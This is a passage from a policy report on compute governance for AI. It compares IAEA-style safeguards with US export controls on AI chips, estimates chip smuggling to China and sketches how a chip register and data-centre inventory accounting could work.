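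Defenders reply that safeguards need not cover most uses of AI. Belfield would focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. The agreement that Barnett analyses would prohibit only training runs above a set amount of computing, and would let people keep using existing models. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would hardly be affected. This addresses the concern that AI has many uses, but not the concern that its value increases gradually, since a model just below any threshold will be almost as capable as one just above it.

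Stewart (2023) raises a different objection, about political will, in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*. He argues that states strengthened nuclear safeguards in response to urgent threats that they agreed were real. In 2023, he saw no established path by which AI could destroy the world, and thought states would not act together until they agreed on the danger. Barnett, who does not claim that they agree now, argues that governments should take fairly cheap steps early, including tracking chips, so that they can still restrain AI if they later decide to. Even cheap steps need some agreement, particularly if foreign inspectors are to visit military data centres.

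Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, a summary of Stewart's article, lists the dominance of private companies as another difference. This difference seems weak, because private companies also run many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects, and their governments require them to let inspectors in.

### Copying

Software is easy to copy. Barnett puts the leading downloadable models at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Afina and Lewis argue that AI's intangibility makes it "difficult, if not impossible, to contain", and conclude that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for it.

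Barnett accepts much of this. Once a dangerous model exists, a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to monitor even small groups of chips, since a few are enough to run the model. He proposes stopping anyone from training such a model while training still takes thousands of chips.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, takes the opposite approach. Because anyone can already download some models, Gomes would build controls into the chips that run them and have a body similar to the IAEA oversee the system. But Gomes also notes that people run compressed versions of these models on consumer hardware, which a register of data-centre chips would not include. Barnett's reply is more convincing, although it fails once someone trains and releases a dangerous model.

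### Better algorithms

The strongest objection to a chip inventory, which Sastry and colleagues conceded, is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing, so any threshold has to keep coming down. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals, despite limited access to chips.

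The computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls each year, but estimates of how fast vary widely. A much-cited 2024 study found that it fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models released from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

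MIRI's figure measures how little compute a later developer needs to match what someone else has already achieved. This is the right measure for safeguards, which must account for latecomers with small, hidden stocks of chips. But the method fits trend lines to very few models, which can produce absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a similar approach, used carelessly, could show a 5¹²-fold (about 240-million-fold) improvement per year.

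*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) is at the low end. Epoch AI calculates that the paper's results imply a rate of about 2.2 times a year for large training runs. The table below applies four of these rates to a capability that takes 25,000 H100s three months to train today, keeping the type of chip and the training time fixed. The last column shows when training would need only 10,000 H100s, the size below which satellites may miss a data centre.

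| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | H100s needed after one year | H100s needed after three years | Time until 10,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | 11,200 | 2,250 | 14 months |
| 2024 study | 3-fold | 8,300 | 930 | 10 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2,500 | 25 | 5 months |
| MIRI's highest | 60-fold | 420 | 1 | 3 months |

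After three years, the estimates differ by a factor of thousands. But even at the slowest rate, the job falls below the satellite limit in a little over a year, so an inventory that relied on spotting large buildings would not stay useful for long.

One reply is that most of the gains from better algorithms may only be available to developers with a lot of computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. If the pattern holds, someone with a small hidden cluster would benefit much less than the averages suggest.

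Epoch AI finds this plausible but far from proven. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the conclusions about large models extrapolate the trend five orders of magnitude further. Better training data also explains part of the progress, and small developers can benefit from that. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and needed 3% of the computing.

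Defenders of chip counting can also point to Epoch AI's finding that the computing power used to train frontier language models still grows fivefold a year. A chip count would therefore continue to cover whoever is training the most capable models, but it would gradually stop covering people who reproduce older ones. How much this matters depends on whether those older models are dangerous.

Koopmanschap and Barten probably have the best reply, because it holds even if progress is fast. They divide the job into monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Finding hidden chips becomes unworkable as the threshold falls, since a small cluster can be in almost any building. Tracking new chips does not depend on the threshold in the same way, because inspectors would follow each chip from the factory. On this view, fast progress is a reason to start a register early, before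 more chips end up with unknown owners.

Barnett doubts that tracking alone would be enough for more than a few months. He would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors might regularly interview leading researchers, but he concedes that states may refuse access to secret programmes. He expects that controlling AI by controlling computing hardware would become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could ever train a dangerous model.

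### Which hardware measures suit a treaty

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, classifies 20 measures by how close they are to use, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The paper also rates how well each would suit domestic regulation, a deal between two states, a multilateral treaty with inspectors, and self-regulation by industry.

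Chip registers, physical inspections, power monitoring and supply-chain controls all score highly for use in a treaty, which Ansari attributes to their similarity to IAEA practice. Several less familiar measures also score highly, but none is ready to use.

| Measure | What it would do | Nuclear counterpart | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Check chips and factories on site | Inspections | Deployable now |
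| Power monitoring | Find large data centres by their electricity use | Environmental sampling | Deployable now, for rough detection |
| Supply-chain controls | Restrict chipmaking machines and watch factories | Limits on enrichment technology | Partly deployable now |
| Chip register | Follow each chip from factory to disposal | Material accountancy | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Count the operations a chip performs | None | Needs research |
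| Proof of training | Let inspectors confirm how a developer trained a model | None | Needs research |
| Hardware off-switch | Stop a chip that lacks a current licence | None | Needs research |

Tools for inspecting chips correspond only loosely to nuclear ones. Inspectors can learn what a plant has been doing from a particle of enriched uranium, but they cannot use an electricity meter to distinguish AI training from climate modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

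Broadly, the measures that count chips are ready or nearly so, while those that would reveal or limit what the chips do still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop measures built into the chips, plus another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Meanwhile, chipmaking may spread beyond today's few companies, and distributed training may make large data centres less necessary. Governments lose their leverage over chip designs by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. All these ratings and dates come from one author's reading of the literature, not from a panel of experts.

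Ansari also takes a lesson from IAEA seals, which reveal tampering without preventing it. A state with an advanced laboratory could probably defeat the protections on one chip, but doing so for thousands would be impractical. Chip security therefore would not have to be perfect, as long as tampering left traces that inspectors could find. Ansari worries more about a state planting a hidden flaw during design or manufacturing, because every chip in that production run would have it.

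Ansari considers a chip register a near-term possibility, while Krawec gives the hardware inventory report a low rating. Their ratings differ because Ansari's readiness scale covers the engineering, while Krawec also considers who could make companies report. A national government could require such reports from data centres on its own territory without waiting for an international body, but other countries would have to decide whether to believe the reports.

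## United States export controls on AI chips, and smuggling

American export law is the strongest control on AI chips in force today. It applies to chips from the United States and to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. TSMC relies on American machines and design software to make advanced AI chips, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can block a shipment of them from Taiwan to Malaysia.

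### Which chips need a licence

Each item on the US control list has a classification number. AI chips above certain limits fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The limits come from a rule that BIS (2023) issued in October 2023, and they depend on two scores. The first, total processing performance (TPP), measures speed:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation**

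TPP uses the dense rate, as Epoch AI's unit does. Chips can do more operations a second on shorter numbers, so TPP uses the bit length that gives the highest result. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The second score, performance density, is the TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.

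A chip falls into the top tier of 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Without the density test, a designer could divide an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP just under 4,000, and sell customers four times as many. With the test, each smaller chip would need a licence because its density would still be about 19. A lower tier covers somewhat weaker chips. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their designer does not make or market them for data centres, an exemption that covers most gaming cards.

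Precise limits encourage companies to design chips just below them. Nvidia built the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier starts for chips of its density. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a finished model. Neither TPP nor the H100-equivalent measures memory speed. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 even though it was below the limit, and it lifted that restriction three months later.

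### How BIS decides on a licence

Before shipping, an exporter has to establish what the chip is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Any of these can mean the exporter needs a licence. BIS reviews licence applications with other departments, including Defense and State.

The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for licence applications to export to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For other destinations that need a licence, it set a presumption of approval, so officials would normally refuse only if they found a specific problem.

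Licensing also depends on where the buyer is headquartered. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Europe orders H100s, the exporter needs a licence, and the presumption of approval does not apply. Companies became unsure whether this requirement had survived later rule changes, and in May 2026 BIS confirmed that it had, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The same guidance let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice, but BIS did not define "bona fide" (Holland & Knight, 2026).

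### Changes since 2022

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip exceeded limits on both its processing speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling chips to China. A year later BIS dropped the connection test and introduced the limits described above. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through resellers.

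In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, and for the weights (the trained parameters) of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Most countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, also faced a cap on chip imports. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap at 790 million TPP per country between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. That is less than a fifth of the computing capacity of Colossus 1.

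To enforce the caps, BIS would have had to keep a running total for each country, a simple form of accounting. It never did, and in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The United States then loosened its controls on China. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export some chips there case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The H200 qualifies because it has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, but the B200's TPP of about 40,000 is too high.

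To get a licence, applicants must show that the total TPP they send to China will be no more than half of what they ship to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. They must also describe how the buyer will keep prohibited users from logging in remotely. The chips must go to a laboratory in the United States for testing, which allows the government to collect a 25% tariff.

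*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s under this policy. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone could verify compliance with the conditions once the chips were in China, where a buyer could redirect them or hide the real user behind a shell company.

China's government also limited the trade. Tang and Tran describe reports that it approved imports selectively and sometimes required companies to also buy Chinese chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

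In March 2026 the Commerce Department was considering a return to worldwide licensing. Under a draft, foreign buyers would have needed US approval for AI chips, with closer scrutiny of larger orders. A department spokesperson denied that this revived the diffusion rule, according to Digital Watch's *AI chips exports face tighter US oversight under new proposal*. The rule BIS issued in November was narrower and formally repealed the diffusion rule.

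### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre operator in Malaysia could therefore buy H100s and rent them to a developer in Beijing.

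BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12 million TPP, either in one data centre or across several that work together as a single system.

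The threshold of 12 million is equivalent to about 758 H100s, each rated at 15,832, or 95 servers of eight chips. These chips would draw about half a megawatt, while satellites reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts. A training run that uses 25,000 H100s for three months would take more than eight years on 758, so the threshold is low compared with what a leading developer needs.

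A low threshold makes it harder to evade controls by splitting up the work. Before the rule came out, Tang and Tran reported that some experts they consulted thought that if a developer could divide a job among ten clusters, the threshold might have to be a tenth of the job size officials wanted to control. Catching such a developer would also require cloud companies to compare customers' behaviour across accounts, including that of ordinary researchers and businesses. The November rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, but it leaves open how officials would detect a customer who rents smaller amounts from unconnected companies.

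The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for that change. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees.

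This brings US law closer to safeguards, which also follow an item after its sale. But the data centre has to check its own customers and apply for the licence itself, and the rule does not create regular inspections that would reveal a false answer.

The same rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers at higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States can receive chips in these countries without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. These reports could give BIS a partial record of American companies' chips in the five countries.

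Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they have grounds to conclude otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer acceptable grounds when the chip's designer is in a country subject to licence requirements.

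Tang and Tran warn that closing one channel can shift demand to another. If Chinese companies can no longer rent computing power abroad, they may try harder to smuggle chips. It is too soon after the November rule to tell whether this is happening.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the defence bill

Most of these changes came from the executive branch, which can reverse them. The AI Overwatch Act, championed by Senator Jim Banks, would put some limits into law. Faisal reports that it would ban some chip sales to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The ban would cover chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Another provision deals with Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.

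Congressional leaders plan to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Overwatch Act. He also accepted the Chip Security Act, which covers checking where chips are, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines.

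Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one congressional leaders needed to add the three bills. As of 4 December, the leaders were expected to release the combined text within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it and the president would have to sign it. The negotiators' approval makes passage more likely, but a similar chip measure, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

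### What prosecutors and journalists have found

At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, in the public cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed.

The largest case is a US indictment of employees of Supermicro, the server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to an intermediary, which passed servers on to China through brokers. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, during April and May 2025, but it says the intermediary could not have stored or used everything it bought. A visit to the intermediary's premises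 might have revealed this.

The second-largest case comes from comparing imports with inventory, as a safeguards inspector would. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. This gap does not establish that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

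These two cases make up almost 90% of the public total in H100-equivalents. One rests on an unproven indictment and the other on a discrepancy that journalists found. Cases with stronger evidence tend to be much smaller. For example, a plea deal in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

Trade statistics offer a separate check for smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods that pass through a third country. The IAEA looks for the same kind of mismatch when it compares senders' and receivers' reports of nuclear material.

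### Estimating what nobody caught

The first detailed estimate came from CNAS (2025), which put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS used press reports and online listings. Listings that gave a stock figure averaged about 1,200 chips for sellers of whole servers and 400 for sellers of separate cards. Together, they implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

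The model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Epoch AI later used the same ranges for 2024, with 38 to 150 sellers each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, which gives 120,000 chips, close to the CNAS median. Multiplying the two low ends would give about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ends would give 1.8 million. The published range is narrower because both numbers are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

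Most of the uncertainty is about how much each seller sells. The high estimate of sales per seller is nearly 60 times the low one, compared with four times for the number of sellers. Journalists can count shops that advertise banned chips, but they have only scattered evidence of each shop's sales.

Epoch AI estimated the total through 2025 in two ways. The first starts with the public allegations and reduces them to allow for false or exaggerated claims. It then scales the result up for smuggling that nobody has detected. If investigators have found 100,000 chips and detect 80% of all smuggling, the true total is 125,000. If they detect only 10%, it is a million. Epoch AI uses roughly this range, with a median of 25%. (A footnote in its report gives the top of the range as 60%.)

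No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It reasons that smugglers who sell repeatedly are easier to find than a single shipment, because investigators who catch them can trace their earlier deals. This is plausible, but the model's central figure depends heavily on the analogy with tax evasion and fraud.

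Epoch AI's second method follows CNAS in estimating sales inside China, where trading in these chips is legal and sellers therefore advertise. It widens the range for the number of sellers to 20–200 for 2025, because fewer journalists were counting them, and allows for larger sales in the months when the H20 was restricted. It then adds chips that buyers obtain without a broker, assuming brokers handle about 82% of the trade.

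In principle, the two methods should give the same answer, since someone has to divert each smuggled chip and then pass it to a user. Their ranges overlap, but some cases appear in both sets of evidence, which makes the agreement weaker support for the estimates. Epoch AI combined the two by averaging the simulated results, which, according to its report, narrows the range and raises the median. The combined range is therefore narrower partly because of the averaging, rather than better evidence.

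| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as Epoch AI reports it | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sales in China | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
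| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, combined, in chips | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.1 million |

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025, but does not name the source. The figure is close to Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips and to the 452,000 H100-equivalents estimated by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. It may have come from either, so it is probably not independent evidence. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so an error in CNAS's assumptions about sellers could affect all three.

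These figures fit both a pessimistic and an optimistic view of export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity, and its upper estimate more than half, but the median is only about 3% of the world's capacity. Smuggled chips can also cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, so the controls raise costs for Chinese developers even when they fail to stop a shipment.

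Changes in policy could matter as much as smuggling. The sale of nearly a million H200s under the January rule would have added more computing capacity than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent.

### How BIS looks for diversion

BIS has no running inventory of exported chips to compare with what buyers have on site. Tavenner lists BIS's main sources of information as trade and licensing records, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' reports of their own violations, and visits to buyers abroad, known as end-use checks. These sources have led to prosecutions. But apart from the visits, enforcement mostly starts from a record or a suspicion, so a well-documented sale to a plausible buyer may attract no attention.

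The controls are also harder to enforce because many companies handle a chip before it reaches the user. Each sale is another chance to divert it, often in a country where American investigators have limited powers.

Companies sometimes do their own checks. In one case in Epoch AI's collection, a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to confirm that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Nvidia has technical knowledge that an inspector would need, but it also earns money from the sale.

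CSIS says BIS lacks the staff, tools and reach to follow chips through long supply chains. It recommends more investigators, officers based in countries where diversion is common, and more rigorous end-use checks. It gives no figures for BIS's staff or inspections, so it is hard to judge the size of the shortfall or compare the agency with the IAEA.

More staff would make it easier to find missing exports, but export controls would still not cover chips that stay in the United States. This gap is acceptable in a policy aimed at China, but not in a system for verifying an international limit on AI computing, because other governments would want evidence that American companies were complying.

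### Export controls compared with safeguards

One major advantage of export controls over a treaty is that they work without the consent of the country they target. The United States restricted sales to China in October 2022 without asking China to agree on the danger or admit inspectors. It can also respond quickly when companies find a way around a rule.

The same freedom makes the controls unpredictable. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government announced worldwide licensing, abandoned it, restricted H20 exports, allowed them again, opened a route for H200 exports and began to control remote access. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, so decisions can depend heavily on politics outside the agency that enforces them. Foreign companies and governments can comment or lobby but cannot vote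 on the rules.

Under safeguards, countries accept inspections partly because they learn about their neighbours in return. Export controls give China no information about American data centres and no reason to report its own chips. Friendly governments gain access to American technology, but the United States can change that access with a new rule. Critics of the March draft warned that tighter controls might drive foreign buyers to suppliers outside the United States.

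| Question | US export controls on AI chips | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The US government sets the rules and BIS issues licences. Congress can change both. | States agree to the rules by treaty. The IAEA carries out inspections and reports to its Board. |
| Who is bound? | Exporters, resellers, factories and data centres that deal in controlled chips, including many outside the United States. | States that have accepted an agreement, which in turn regulate their plant operators. |
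| Do they cover domestic stocks? | No. Companies can buy and use chips within the United States without an export licence. | Yes, for non-nuclear-weapon states. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which civil plants to offer. |
| Does anyone check after delivery? | Sometimes, through end-use checks and investigations. There is no regular count. | Yes, through yearly counts, inspections, seals and cameras, provided that inspectors have access. |
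| What do members gain? | There is no membership. Approved buyers get chips. | Access to nuclear trade, and some assurance that other members are not diverting material. |

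## A register of AI chips

US export controls don't give officials a running count of who holds which chips, but a register would. In a report written before the 2024 election, the research group Convergence Analysis described a possible American register, intended mainly to help enforce export controls. Manufacturers would record each chip they made, and owners would report each transfer. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, had the more ambitious aim of letting governments check each other's large training runs. Inspectors would use the register to choose which chips to examine.

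### Which chips to list

A register needs a rule for which processors count. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the future of AI, counts a processor only if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,000 and its performance density is at least 4. This threshold is just below the A100, Nvidia's best chip in 2021. Shavit's rule is based on connections instead, so it includes data-centre chips with fast links between them and excludes gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090.

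Epoch AI's sales estimates show roughly what a threshold of 4,000 TPP would leave out. In 2024 Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20s, and Google took delivery of about 1.45 million TPU v5e chips, which have a TPP of roughly 3,100. Together, these 2.4 million chips nearly matched the number of H100s and H200s sold that year, 2.7 million, but had only a sixth as much computing power.

Leaving slower chips such as the H20 off the register would save a lot of record-keeping and lose little useful information if the purpose is to watch large training runs. But the H20 runs finished models well, so leaving it out would be a mistake if the register is meant to show who can run them. One compromise is to list every data-centre AI chip but inspect only the faster ones. The factory has to track its output anyway, so the extra entries would add little work, and a designer would gain less by keeping a chip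 just under the threshold.

### Numbers and reports

Many chips already have a serial number burned into the silicon. Software can read this number, and manufacturers often print it on the outside of the chip as well. Shavit would use it as the chip's identity, provided nobody can change it. The circuit board and the server have their own numbers, but technicians replace boards and take servers apart, so those numbers are useful only as extra information.

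A serial number is easy to copy onto a fake chip. A stronger identifier is a secret key stored inside each chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a list from the manufacturer. Someone who knows only the serial number can't produce the signature. Convergence Analysis was sceptical of adding security features to chips because it expected them to be difficult to build and probably possible to bypass. Shavit agrees that an owner with unlimited time and physical access could defeat them, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that inspectors could see.

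To make the first entry in the register, someone has to report how many chips exist. Convergence Analysis thought this would be fairly easy, because Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market and the government would need to deal with only two or three American vendors. But the market share figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon kept for their own use, so those companies would have to report too.

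Shavit would start further back, at the factory, where cameras could watch the key machines. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or finer. Each wafer would have a documented holder at every step until the finished chip reached its owner, and the last holder would be responsible for any wafers or unfinished chips that disappeared. Many processors on a wafer fail their tests, so a dishonest factory could record good processors as defective and have another company package them. Inspectors would need to see the rejects destroyed, or at least count them.

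Later entries in the register would depend on owners reporting sales. The seller and the buyer would both report each sale, as the sender and receiver of nuclear material both report a transfer. American law already requires companies to report transfers of some military goods, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report a sale between themselves. The United States could try to require this by expanding the rule that applies its export law to foreign goods made with American technology, and cut off companies that refused. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to the surveillance. Shavit thought that no single government could monitor the supply chain, and proposed that a group of governments do it on behalf of the rest.

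### One chip from factory to scrap

The table follows an invented chip through a register that records all these events.

| Date | Event | Who reports it | What changes in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | A factory in Taiwan packages and tests the chip | Packaging company and designer | New entry with serial number and model |
| April 2027 | The designer sells it to a server maker | Both companies | Owner and location |
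| June 2027 | A cloud company in Texas buys the server | Both companies | Owner, building and server number |
| February 2029 | The chip fails and goes away for repair | Cloud company and repairer | Status "in repair", with the repairer as holder |
| March 2029 | It returns on a new circuit board | Cloud company and repairer | Back in service, with a new board number |
| August 2030 | A smaller company in Brazil buys it second-hand | Both companies | Owner, country and any export licence |
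| May 2033 | A recycler destroys it | Owner and recycler | Entry closed, but kept |

A purely American register would start to depend on voluntary reporting at the second-hand sale, because the buyer and seller might both be outside the United States. If neither reports the sale, the register will still show the Brazilian company, and only a visit or a remote location check would reveal the error.

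Chips can also go missing during repair. Suppose the cloud company sends away 100 broken chips and gets back 98. The other two may be beyond repair, or the repairer may have fixed and sold them. The register must list the repairer as the holder of each chip until it comes back or is destroyed.

Falsely reporting a working chip as scrapped is probably the best way to hide it. If 1% of 20 million chips failed each year, owners would report 200,000 as scrap, and 5,000 false reports would not stand out. A dead chip can't sign a random number, so the recycler has to rely on the printed serial number, which is easier to fake. Shavit proposes an investigation when one owner reports a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition. That would catch a careless owner but miss one who wrote off 50 chips a month. A stricter rule would make owners send dead chips to an approved recycler, who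 would check samples before crushing them.

### How many chips there are

By the end of 2025, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million chips. Together these had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, because newer chips made up for older and weaker ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. It assumes that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running, since chips take a few months to install.

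Quarterly sales of computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If that rate held, cumulative sales would reach a little over 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the 60-odd large sites in Epoch AI's database in July had 12 million H100-equivalents, or about 27% of the world's deployed total, which implies a total of about 44 million. This estimate isn't independent, because it also relies on Epoch AI's data. The data include sites still under construction, so the real total in July may have been lower.

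These totals are uncertain. For most individual chips, the top of Epoch AI's range is about twice the bottom. The totals also include retired chips, though there can't be many yet, because most of the stock is less than two years old and chips usually last several years.

Leading developers stop training frontier models on a chip well before it wears out. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. After that, owners are likely to move the chips to less demanding work, sell them or scrap them. The H100 came out in 2022, so if it follows this pattern, developers will stop training frontier models on it in about 2026 or 2027. A register that opened now might therefore have to record many resales and disposals early on, and these are the hardest entries to check.

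### A year's books at one data centre

A data centre can account for its chips with the same equation a nuclear plant uses to account for its nuclear material. The hypothetical operator below starts the year with 96,000 chips.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 1 January | 96,000 |
| New chips delivered | + 16,000 |
| Replacements for failed chips | + 1,800 |
| Transfers to another data centre | − 8,000 |
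| Failed chips returned to the manufacturer | − 2,000 |
| Failed chips scrapped | − 400 |
| **Book stock, 31 December** | **103,400** |
| Physical count | 103,150 |
| **Discrepancy** | **250** |

Chips are separate items, so measurement error can't explain the gap. The operator finds that 160 failed chips went to the manufacturer on 30 December, but nobody recorded the shipment in the books. Another 64 chips are in a storeroom, in eight servers that the counting team missed. After these corrections, the books list 103,240 chips and the count is 103,214, which leaves 26 chips unexplained.

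The total can also be correct when chips have been swapped. If the operator had sold 500 new chips and replaced them with 500 old ones from a warehouse, the total would not change. Inspectors would notice only if they compared each chip's serial number with the register.

### How many chips inspectors must check

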